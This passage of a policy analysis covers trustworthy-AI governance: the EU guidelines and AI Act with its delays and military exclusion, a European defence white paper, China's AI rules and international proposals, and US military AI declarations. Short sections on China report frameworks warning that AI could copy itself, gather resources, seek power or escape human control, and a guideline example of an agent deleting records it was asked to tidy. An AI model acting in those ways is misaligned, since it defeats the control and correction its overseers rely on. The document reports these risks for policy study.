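The European Commission moved towards legislation in February 2020, when its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* proposed an "ecosystem of trust" based on binding rules for high-risk uses. The paper named lack of trust as a main reason for the slow uptake of AI, along with lack of investment and skills. It argued that a clear law would give citizens the confidence to use AI and make companies' obligations clear. More than 350 organisations had tested the experts' list of questions, and their feedback showed that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

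Judging by the Commission's own figures, lack of investment was probably a bigger problem for European AI than lack of trust. In 2016 investors put about €3.2 billion into AI in Europe, compared with €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. Without funding to develop European diagnostic software, for example, hospitals could not buy it even if they trusted it more than any other.

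The AI Act followed in 2024. It bans a few practices, such as "social scoring", in which an authority rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse in unrelated matters. Makers of high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, will have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep logs and let humans oversee it. Foreign companies that sell in the EU must obey the same rules, and fines can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

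### Metzinger's charge of ethics washing

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped write the guidelines as a member of the expert group, was their best-known critic. In April 2019 he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He argued that only people can deserve trust, and that a robust system makes an unscrupulous government or company more effective at doing wrong. He thought the Commission mainly wanted to create new markets, and that its talk of ethics was "elegant public decorations" for an investment plan.

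Part of the complaint concerned the group's membership. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 company representatives, 19 academics and ten people from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. They held workshops and drew up several, but the final guidelines included none.

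Companies were open about their influence. Todorova (2019), in *Ethics as a competitive advantage in the booming artificial intelligence industry*, wrote for IBM that the company had played "an active role" through its researcher Francesca Rossi, and that the guidelines reflected many of IBM's own practices. Involving the companies that build AI was defensible, because guidelines written without them might have been impossible to follow, but these companies also had an obvious interest in keeping the guidelines vague. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on some of the guidelines' text, wrote that he shared Metzinger's disappointment (Haggstrom, 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

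Metzinger still called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, and in the Forschung & Lehre interview *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021) he backed the idea that trustworthy technology could be Europe's unique selling point. But he doubted that big companies were sincere about it. He thought they staged debates about voluntary ethics to delay regulation.

*The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Molavi Vasse'i, 2019) made a similar accusation, calling the guidelines "a procrastination of effective law enforcement". It responded to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), in which the group's coordinator had presented them as a stage in a "continuous journey" towards proper governance. Smuha was mostly right. The Commission proposed binding rules ten months after the guidelines appeared, and the Act came into force about four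 and a half years later.

Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation before she became Commission president in December 2019, so the guidelines were not the only reason for it. Two ethicists from the expert group also complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to them when it wrote the White Paper.

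Metzinger's list of red lines had included social scoring by governments and lethal autonomous weapons. The Act bans social scoring, restoring a principle that the experts had dropped, and enforces the ban with fines. It does not cover autonomous weapons or any other purely military use.

### What the military exclusion covers

Metzinger blamed the arms lobby for the omission. A simpler explanation is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. Lawmakers gave this reason in *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act and added that international law was the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Commission had already set military AI aside in the White Paper. Lobbying may still have discouraged governments from agreeing on separate rules for weapons, which the treaties did not prevent.

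The exclusion depends on what people use a system for, not on who makes it. Suppose a company develops software that recognises vehicles and people in aerial images:

| What happens to the software | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells it only to armies, for military use | No |
| The company sells it to armies and police forces | Yes, although the armies' own use stays outside the Act |
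| An army buys the civilian version and adapts it for targeting | Not to the army's use |
| An army lends its military version to a rescue service after a flood | Yes, and the rescue service has to make sure that it complies |

An army can therefore benefit from a law that doesn't bind it. A company that wants to sell its software to the police as well as the army has to document and test it, and the army can ask to see the results. But the company could also build a separate military version and skip that work, which would be tempting if the army wanted the software quickly.

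The Act also excludes national security, where the line is less clear. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. When police use face recognition to find someone planning a bombing, they are arguably protecting both.

Existing rules and policies partly fill the gap. The law of war applies to every European army, each country has its own weapons reviews and policies, and most EU members have signed up to NATO's principles. None of these replaces the AI Act. The law of war, for example, forbids a commander to attack civilians but doesn't specify how many images an engineer must test the software on.

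Caligiani, Gijsbers and Padberg, in *The role of ethical and responsible AI in European defence and security*, warn that national policies could diverge so much that European forces have trouble working together. They want European firms to turn ethical requirements into a competitive advantage that wins the trust of allies. All three work for FGS Global, a consultancy that advises companies. They give no example of an army that chose a supplier because it met ethical requirements.

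### From scenario to test

The most detailed European attempt to fill the gap is the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). The agency helps EU countries develop military equipment together. Volunteers wrote the white paper as "food for thought", and it does not bind any government. Companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA, employed ten of the 16 listed authors, a larger share than in Metzinger's group.

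The working group proposed five steps for deciding what an AI system must do. One of its examples is defence against drones, so imagine an air force that wants AI to protect an airfield:

1. The team describes a realistic scenario. The airfield lies next to a town, airliners pass nearby, and attacks may come at night.
2. It works out which rules the scenario brings into play, such as the law of war, the rules of engagement and aviation safety standards.
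3. It compares what the air force can do now with what the scenario and the rules demand, and selects regulations to deal with the gaps. The existing radar may be unable to tell a drone from a large bird.
4. It defines the problem that the AI must solve, which here is sorting drones from birds and aircraft fast enough for an operator to act.
5. It assesses the military advantage that the AI would bring while still obeying those rules.

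A European team that follows the five steps considers military advantage twice. In the first step, its scenario should illustrate where AI could provide an advantage. The team formally assesses that advantage at the end, after it has settled the constraints. This order protects safety better than the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which lets a board waive rules that cause delays. If a system offers no advantage under the rules, the European team should give up the system rather than relax them.

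The third step is the weak point because a team that selects its own regulations can choose lenient ones. The AI Act would prevent this for civilian products but doesn't apply to weapons. Defining the problem fourth is also odd, because a team that began with the problem might notice that nets over the aircraft would solve it more cheaply than AI.

Next, the team looks for requirements in existing frameworks, including the EU's 2019 guidelines, NATO's principles and an American framework for managing AI risk. The team would still have to turn a word like "robust" into numbers. It might decide that the system may miss at most one drone in 100 and may mistake at most one airliner in 10,000 for a drone. To be 95 percent confident that the system met the second limit, testers would need to show it about 30,000 airliners without it mistaking any for a drone. They would probably have to simulate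 most of those airliners.

The working group describes a "W-shaped" development process in which engineers check the model on the computers where they built it and again on the equipment where it will run. The second check matters because shrinking a model to fit a chip in a vehicle may introduce new errors. The group also refers to the Safety Integrity Levels, the established engineering scale that Khlaaf and Myers West want developers to respect. It also recommends relying more on "runtime assurance", monitoring a system while it operates. That is sensible for situations that no tester foresaw, but if the monitor detects an error just as a missile is about to launch, there is very little time to correct it.

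The paper is much weaker on the people an attack might harm. The working group added "allied", "neutral" and "opponent" to a civilian list of those an AI system affects. A family living beside the airfield would presumably be neutral, but the group defines neutral subjects as ones that "focus on advancing AI technologies for general purposes". Britain's directive, by contrast, tells teams to consider even the targets of an attack.

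The recommendations begin with sovereignty, meaning Europe's control over its own defence systems. They also include a shared European record of AI risks in defence and better testing facilities. The agency expected to use some of the recommendations in its next action plan on AI, but governments are free to ignore them.

### The law that arrived late

By the time the white paper appeared, the AI Act was falling behind schedule. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the Act's technical standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Companies need these standards to know, for example, how to measure the "appropriate" level of accuracy that the law requires. NATO's certificate for responsible AI was also delayed.

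In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the Act, and lawmakers agreed the following summer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late standards and slow preparations by national governments among the reasons, and concludes that these delays had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

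Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, sets out the new dates for high-risk systems. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the new bans, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* covers the watermarking rule, which helps people detect AI-made content. In early December 2026 the position is:

| Duty | Status |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring and some other practices | In force since February 2025 |
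| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Watermarking by systems that were on the market before August 2026 | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk AI, such as recruitment software | From 2 December 2027 |
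| Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys | From 2 August 2028 |

The retreat is only partial. The EU also added two bans, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the changes for a broad pause. The new dates are fixed, so officials can't delay the duties further without another change to the law.

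But the postponed duties would do the most to help inspectors check whether AI is "trustworthy", and they will start to apply more than eight and a half years after the guidelines. Lawmakers insisted that they were not lowering protection, which is hard to accept for the period of the delay. If a biased recruitment program rejects someone in early 2027, she can still rely on discrimination law, but the program's maker won't yet have to meet the Act's requirements for data and logs that might help her prove her case.

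Lawmakers also softened some duties permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support their learning. AI inside products can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component", which under the new text depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do. Software that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger has a safety function, while software that shortens waiting times does not. The distinction is reasonable, but as with Britain's risk ratings, it gives a system's builders some say in how closely others examine it.

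The delay also casts doubt on the value of the brand. If customers paid more for trustworthy AI, companies that were ready in August 2026 should have been eager to show it, and the rest should have hurried to catch up. Instead, companies told the Commission that the rules were a burden. The Commission's theory could still be right if each company benefits from public trust in AI but prefers to leave the expensive work of earning it to competitors. In that case, the industry needs a binding law, and postponing it was a mistake.

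### Money for sovereignty

The Commission has given more attention to computing power. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 included measures on computing, data and skills, as OVE's *EU values as a catalyst for European AI growth?* describes. The plan envisaged up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, for which the Commission hoped to raise €20 billion. In 2018 it had hoped to attract about that much public and private investment each year for all of European AI. The Commission had already argued in its White Paper that investment in computing would increase Europe's "technological sovereignty", its ability to manage without foreign technology.

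Frieden (2026), Luxembourg's prime minister, still made the older argument in a speech in Brussels in May 2026, saying that the use of AI must be grounded in European values, "because progress needs purpose". The two aims are compatible. Metzinger had warned in 2021 that Microsoft, Facebook or Google could switch Europe off in a serious crisis. A European army has good reason to distrust software that a foreign company or government could withdraw, and the Pentagon had much the same fear about Anthropic.

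But sovereignty is a different kind of trustworthiness from the one in the guidelines. A computing centre in Europe protects its users from a foreign cut-off, but it does not make a model more accurate or less biased.

### Has trust sold anything?

There is little evidence that trustworthy AI has become an industrial asset for the European Union. European companies do sell AI abroad, but nobody appears to have shown that foreign customers choose it because it meets European ethical standards. The leading general-purpose models come from the United States and China.

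Trustworthy AI was also a weak brand for European companies because their competitors could use it too. The AI Act applies to everyone who sells AI in Europe, so an American company that complies can call its product just as trustworthy as a French one. IBM was already advertising ethics as its own competitive advantage in June 2019, two months after the guidelines came out. If other countries adopt the same rules, European companies will find it easier to sell there, but so will every other company that complies. The EU can therefore spread its rules without European companies selling any more AI.

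The Act may also help European companies by shielding them from foreign competition. *Europe*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the ethics of AI, interprets the EU's emphasis on ethics partly as an attempt to raise the standards for entering its wealthy market. Such standards can keep out careless foreign suppliers, but complying with them takes a larger share of a small European company's income than of Google's. Lawmakers recognised this in 2026 when they extended some of the Act's relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

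### Have the rules spread?

There is better evidence that the EU has influenced AI rules elsewhere than that its approach has increased sales. The EU was closely involved in writing the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which the G20 endorsed within weeks. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, has been helping the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, develop a method for assessing how AI affects human rights and democracy. South Korea passed a general AI law with special duties for "high-impact" systems, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024.

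Similar rules elsewhere don't prove that other governments copied the EU, however. Governments that want to regulate AI without banning it will naturally start with the most dangerous uses. The EU has also borrowed from others, adjusting the Act's definition of an AI system to match the OECD's more closely. Schmid and colleagues call the EU's role as a promoter of international norms "self-appointed", which seems fair when other countries can take ideas from several places.

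Some countries have not followed the EU's lead. Canada's bill on high-impact AI died in January 2025 when its parliament was suspended, and Japan passed a law that year that promotes AI and imposes no fines. Companies don't always apply European rules worldwide. Building two versions of a car is expensive, but a software company can withhold a product from Europe. Meta did this with some of its models in 2024, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

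Because of the delay, the EU, a leader in AI regulation, will apply its rules for high-risk systems almost two years after South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. South Korea's government promised not to impose fines at first, and Colorado postponed its own law in 2025. Governments now deciding whether to imitate the AI Act can't yet see how its main requirements work in practice.

Europe has had the least influence on military AI, because the countries that borrowed its general approach often exempted military AI too. South Korea's law doesn't cover AI that serves only national defence or security, and the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty, which the EU, Britain and the United States signed, leaves out national defence altogether.

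## China: controllable AI at home and governance leadership abroad

China competes with the European Union for influence over other countries' AI rules. Its leaders describe trustworthy AI as "safe, reliable and controllable", and President Xi Jinping promised such AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). "Safe" and "controllable" have broader meanings in Chinese than in English, while "reliable" means roughly the same in both.

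The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so official translators sometimes write "safe" and sometimes "secure". A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice has an *anquan* problem, and so does one that spreads criticism of the Communist Party. "Controllable" is similarly broad. Engineers use it to describe a machine that people can predict and switch off, while officials can also use it to mean technology that stays under the Party's authority and that no foreign government can withdraw.

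Both meanings appear in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry wants developers to make AI more explainable and to keep it under human control. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". A foreign chatbot that accurately described the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 could be explainable and under human control but still, in the Party's view, manipulate opinion or interfere in China's social order.

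### What the rules at home control

China's strictest AI rules concern what chatbots may tell the public. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to people in China must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites the overthrow of the state. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the authorities.

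A 2024 technical document set numerical thresholds for these duties. In testing, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the sample questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Some of the questions it should answer are about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question on a sensitive subject.

This has the form of a real safety practice, since someone other than the developer set the threshold, as Khlaaf and Myers West want for military AI. But much of the test measures political obedience, although the document also covers discrimination and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. Political screening can begin earlier, with the training data. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) lists a Chinese collection of training text among efforts to keep such data "ideologically pure",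 the translator's phrase rather than an official one.

Chinese regulators also worry about AI escaping human control, but they have mostly dealt with this in guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea through successive safety frameworks. In September 2024, the drafters wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and sought power. A year later they added that such an AI's intelligence might first make a sudden "leap", and they made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect told 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that a third version, from September 2026, also names the risk.

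Joint guidelines of May 2026 on AI agents are more practical. For example, if an agent meant to tidy a company's records starts deleting them, its developer should, under the guidelines, be able to notice, stop the agent and restore the files. The user should also keep the final say over the agent's decisions. Developers may commission outside safety assessments but don't have to accept independent monitors inside the company.

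China still has no single national law on AI, though Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that officials have promised to speed up work on one. At a briefing on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the national planning agency announced safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. Wang also said developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and flaws, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). A legal duty to report incidents would be a considerable improvement on voluntary frameworks, especially if the reports were public.

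The article's claim that this is among the world's most comprehensive safety frameworks is premature, because the law doesn't exist yet. The government planned a draft AI law in 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from its 2025 programme. Wang also offered companies transition periods and "sandboxes", in which they can test products under lighter rules. Chinese officials evidently face the same complaints about regulatory burden as European officials.

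### What defence writers worry about

These civilian rules don't show how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) handles AI. Xi has told it to speed up "intelligentisation", the use of AI throughout warfare, and Chinese strategists see this as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, CSET researcher Bresnick (2024) looked for strategists' doubts in 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, concentrating on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16.

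Their case for trustworthy AI is much like the Pentagon's. Some feared that commanders would not trust recommendations nobody could explain. Others warned that unpredictable systems could start or escalate a war, or attack civilians and friendly troops. One worried about opaque algorithms in nuclear early-warning systems. Bresnick concludes that distrust would make soldiers less likely to use AI effectively, or at all.

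Some of the obstacles are worse for China than for the United States. China last fought a war more than four decades ago, so it has little combat data for training models. Exercises are a poor substitute, because the simulated enemy may not try as hard as a real one to jam radios or hide its vehicles. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it.

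Testing was another weakness. Writers complained that the PLA lacked common standards for evaluating intelligent weapons and that tests were expensive. They also pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Some wanted each manufacturer to test its own part before engineers linked the parts. A drone that flies well alone may collide with others in a swarm.

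The 59 articles can't show how common such doubts are, because Bresnick selected them for discussing obstacles and they make up less than half of the 130. Bresnick also treated some recommendations as admissions of weakness, reasoning that Chinese authors can't safely criticise the PLA. That is sensible, but an engineer who recommends more research on sensors may only be seeking funding. Nearly all the articles predate ChatGPT, so they contain little about the language models that armies now want to use.

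### Who may fire

Chinese military writers also ask who should command intelligent weapons. In *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, Metcalf (2022) argues that this is the PLA's main ethical problem. The PLA is the Party's army, and its writers treat military ethics as a political subject in which obedience to the Party comes first. A weapon that chooses its own targets makes Party control harder to maintain, because at some point its operator hands control to software. Metcalf compares using such weapons while keeping absolute Party control to squaring the circle.

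The PLA has no public policy on the ethics of military AI, and its researchers tend to approach the subject indirectly. An officer worried about accountability may summarise Western scholars who share the worry, and so avoid telling the Party what to do. But the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has published some fairly open discussion.

In 2020, two of the newspaper's contributors warned that when a smart weapon makes a mistake, its designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors all share the blame, which makes it hard to hold any of them responsible. Like Elke Schwarz, they feared that quicker and more efficient operations would make war more frequent. They also feared that a side without such weapons might turn to terrorism. The following year the newspaper printed a debate on autonomous weapons without taking a side. One writer expected machines to do nearly all the fighting, while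 the other insisted that humans must keep the "right to fire", citing the civilians killed by American drones.

If Metcalf is right, the Party has a selfish reason to keep humans in command, even if doing so causes delay. The Pentagon's adoption argument for safeguards lost its force when Hegseth decided that they slowed things down. Chinese leaders who feared losing authority over their own weapons would still want control when they were in a hurry, perhaps more than ever. But this motive protects the chain of command rather than civilians, since a drone that promptly obeys an order to bomb a market is fully controllable.

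None of the articles on AI ethics that Metcalf examined discussed the Party, a gap in the evidence that the study acknowledges. The Party's authority may be too obvious to mention, or the writers may have had the same worries as engineers elsewhere. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, give Metcalf some support. After mapping official, military and academic sources, they identified Party-led human control as one of three defining principles, along with ethics based on national sovereignty and a deliberate use of ambiguity.

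The ambiguity is clearest on autonomous weapons. China has repeatedly supported a legal ban, but in 2018 it described the weapons it had in mind as lethal, fully autonomous, indiscriminate, capable of evolving by themselves and impossible to stop once launched. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and a drone that finds its own targets but can be switched off would fall outside the description. In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) find "many shades of grey" in China's idea of human control. Metcalf expects the PLA to field autonomous weapons once it is satisfied that it can control them.

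### What outsiders can check

Foreign researchers can learn a fair amount about what the PLA buys. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes a study of 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. Such notices can name a supplier and a product, but they can't show how often the product fails, whether anyone tested it against jamming, or whether an officer ever rejected it.

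GAO counted the Pentagon's vacant posts and missing requirements. Britain has at least published its directive and a summary of compliance. The PLA has published nothing comparable, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers have solved the problems in Bresnick's articles or whether its commanders follow the principles that Chinese diplomats announce. The PLA may test its systems thoroughly in secret, but that can't reassure foreign governments.

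Civilian AI is easier to examine. Anyone can read China's regulations, and foreign testers, including government institutes in the United States and Britain, can run the models that Chinese companies publish.

### Four offers to the world

China has presented its ideas abroad in a series of documents and, since July 2026, through an international organisation:

| Proposal | What China offers | Main audience | Influence it seeks |
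|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper on military AI, 2021 | Human control of weapons, restraint by major powers | Members of a UN weapons convention | A leading part in writing military rules |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Equal rights to develop AI, open-source technology, aid | Developing countries | Support for a UN-based institution and against export controls |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Cooperation on infrastructure, data and uses of AI | Governments and companies worldwide | An alternative to American plans |
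| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Training and practical cooperation | Its members, many of them developing countries | A permanent institution based in Shanghai |

The military paper has the strictest language on safety. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues that weapons must stay under human control and that states must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. This wording is firmer than the American demand for "appropriate levels" of human judgement. But the paper proposes no inspections and asks states to observe "national or regional ethical norms", which lets each government judge itself.

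They also urged major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage". Such a rule would most constrain the leading country, which most of Bresnick's authors thought was the United States. The state-owned China Daily praised the paper in *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021) as an effort to "actively lead" international security governance. Takshashila, an Indian research institute, also thought that China wanted to look responsible, in a short analysis titled *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*.

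By 2023 the emphasis had moved from restraint to fairness. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's programme of loans and construction projects abroad (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The initiative promises every country equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system, and opposes disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier, so the initiative turned a Chinese grievance into a principle that other governments could support.

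*China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), from a Singapore research institute, distinguishes China's approach from the European focus on regulation by its emphasis on equal rights to development. This emphasis appeals to governments that want AI companies but have few to regulate. China went further in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), calling AI an "international public good". ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) noted that the plan appeared a few days after the White House published its own.

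China proposed a world AI body in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports, from a foreign ministry briefing, that by November the body had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement.

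The agreement commits the organisation to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but in the briefing the ministry emphasised practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries. Published accounts mention no power to test models, inspect companies or penalise members. So far, the organisation looks more like a development agency than a safety regulator, which is probably what many of its members want.

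Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If the 134 countries in the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, shared them equally, each would get about seven a year. Seven trained officials a year won't create an AI industry, but they could matter a good deal to a small country whose ministry has none.

The new organisation is awkward for China's own argument because it lies outside the UN system. In 2023 China backed discussions within the UN on an international institution, and its officials still complain that other countries bypass the UN. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. His goodwill helps, but it doesn't give the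 UN authority over the organisation.

### Chinese criticism of Western claims

Chinese critics object to Western governments and companies defining AI safety, but rarely to safety as an aim. When American technology leaders called for slower AI development in September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). *Global Times*, a combative state newspaper, called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War" tactic.

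The suspicion has some basis. A general slowdown would preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead when it began, and American politicians have often defended chip controls and safety in the same speech. But a proposal can serve the interests of the country making it and still reduce the risk, as China's own call for military restraint shows.

Other criticism is more specific. The *PLA Daily* writer who cited American drone strikes was comparing Western principles with Western conduct, which is a fair test. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University argued that current language models are seriously deficient in predictability, stability and security, according to Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. His argument largely agrees with Anthropic's technical case against autonomous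 warfare. It applies equally to Chinese models, but Chinese scholars have much less freedom to apply it to the PLA.

### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026 the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an unusually stark essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very rapidly, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

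The same passage describes criminals using AI to attack water and electricity systems in several cities in 2026, and automated command systems that leave officers less time to catch a machine's mistake before a conflict escalates. Qing Yuan also complains about unnamed countries that impose export controls, form exclusive clubs and push a single set of values on everyone else. In this account, Americans and Europeans start from individual rights, while developing countries balance the individual with the public interest and care more about a fair chance to develop.

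The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants red lines, monitoring and emergency plans that keep AI under human control, but doesn't call for slower development. The essay proposes starting international cooperation with the least divisive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may build trust, but it would also leave the danger to human survival until later, even though the essay describes models that are already hard to restrain.

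Nobody outside the leadership knows how much policy weight the essay carries. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same post notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on the journal's website 11 days later, repeated the warning about human survival.

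The idea was not new in China either. Metcalf found that specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science warned in 2019 that a self-improving superintelligence might enslave humanity.

### Leadership or real concern

China's emphasis on AI safety can be read as a bid to lead the developing world. The timing and audiences of its proposals support this reading, as does their frequent pairing of safety with complaints about American export controls. Xi described the new organisation as a way to answer the call of the Global South, and China's core AI industries, worth about $175 billion in 2025, give it plenty to offer poorer countries.

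But the desire for approval abroad doesn't fully explain China's AI warnings and rules. Regulators developed their ideas about loss of control in Chinese documents for domestic developers, and companies have to pay for tests and registration. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, which would be a reason for concern regardless of China's image abroad. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wanted a comprehensive prevention system set up swiftly.

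China's concern about losing control of AI therefore seems real, but its rules on political content are stronger. It has had binding, numerical tests for political content for years, while the risk of AI escaping control still appears mainly in frameworks, guidelines and plans for a law. No public AI rule applies to the army. This is what one would expect if the Party worries more about AI weakening its control over people than about humans losing control of AI.

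Open models win China more influence than anything else it offers, but they are also the hardest to reconcile with control. Chinese open models made up 17.1 percent of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8 percent for American ones, according to research cited by ifeng. Miailhe says many developing countries fear dependence on foreign technology. For a government with that fear, a model that runs on its own computers is more useful than a declaration, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. But this also means the Chinese developer can't withdraw the model if someone removes the safeguards or discovers a dangerous fault.

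## International declarations on responsible military AI

At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States endorsed the same statement on responsible military AI. China did not endorse the statement from the next summit, and neither country endorsed the one after that. The United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. None of these texts is legally binding, so a government risks little by signing one and can still claim some credit.

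### Ten measures and no new duties

The Declaration has ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, commented on each of them. Steene is a Pentagon adviser who helped to develop the text. Most of the measures resemble something the Pentagon already had:

| Measure | What a state should do | Closest earlier Pentagon rule or plan |
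|---|---|---|
| A | Have its armed forces adopt and carry out the measures | The 2022 Pathway |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep its use of AI lawful | Legal reviews of weapons |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Directive 3000.09 |
| D | Minimise unintended bias | "Equitable" principle |
| E | Ensure that staff take appropriate care | "Responsible" principle |
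| F | Let its own defence staff audit methods, data and documents | "Traceable" principle |
| G | Train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias | The Pathway's plans for training |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | "Reliable" principle |
| I | Test systems throughout their lives | "Reliable" principle |
| J | Be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off | "Governable" principle |

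The United States could therefore sign without changing anything, and was offering to lead on the basis of commitments it had already made to itself. The exercise still had value, because an army with no rules on AI would have to do a great deal of work to satisfy all ten measures.

Six of the Declaration's ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". For testing, Steene and Jenks sensibly justify this wording on the grounds that the Declaration covers both payroll software and missiles, which shouldn't have to be tested equally hard. The drawback is that each government decides for itself what is appropriate.

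Outsiders can't easily check those decisions. Steene and Jenks explain that measure F concerns a state's own defence staff and doesn't require that anyone else be able to audit the state's systems. Endorsers promised to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, which is the closest the text comes to accountability.

The number of endorsing states grew quickly, from 32 on 1 November 2023 to 47 later that month (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023). By March 2024 there were 54, and the State Department hosted 161 people from 60 countries at a first meeting. The endorsers planned three working groups there, and *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) lists Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as the chairs.

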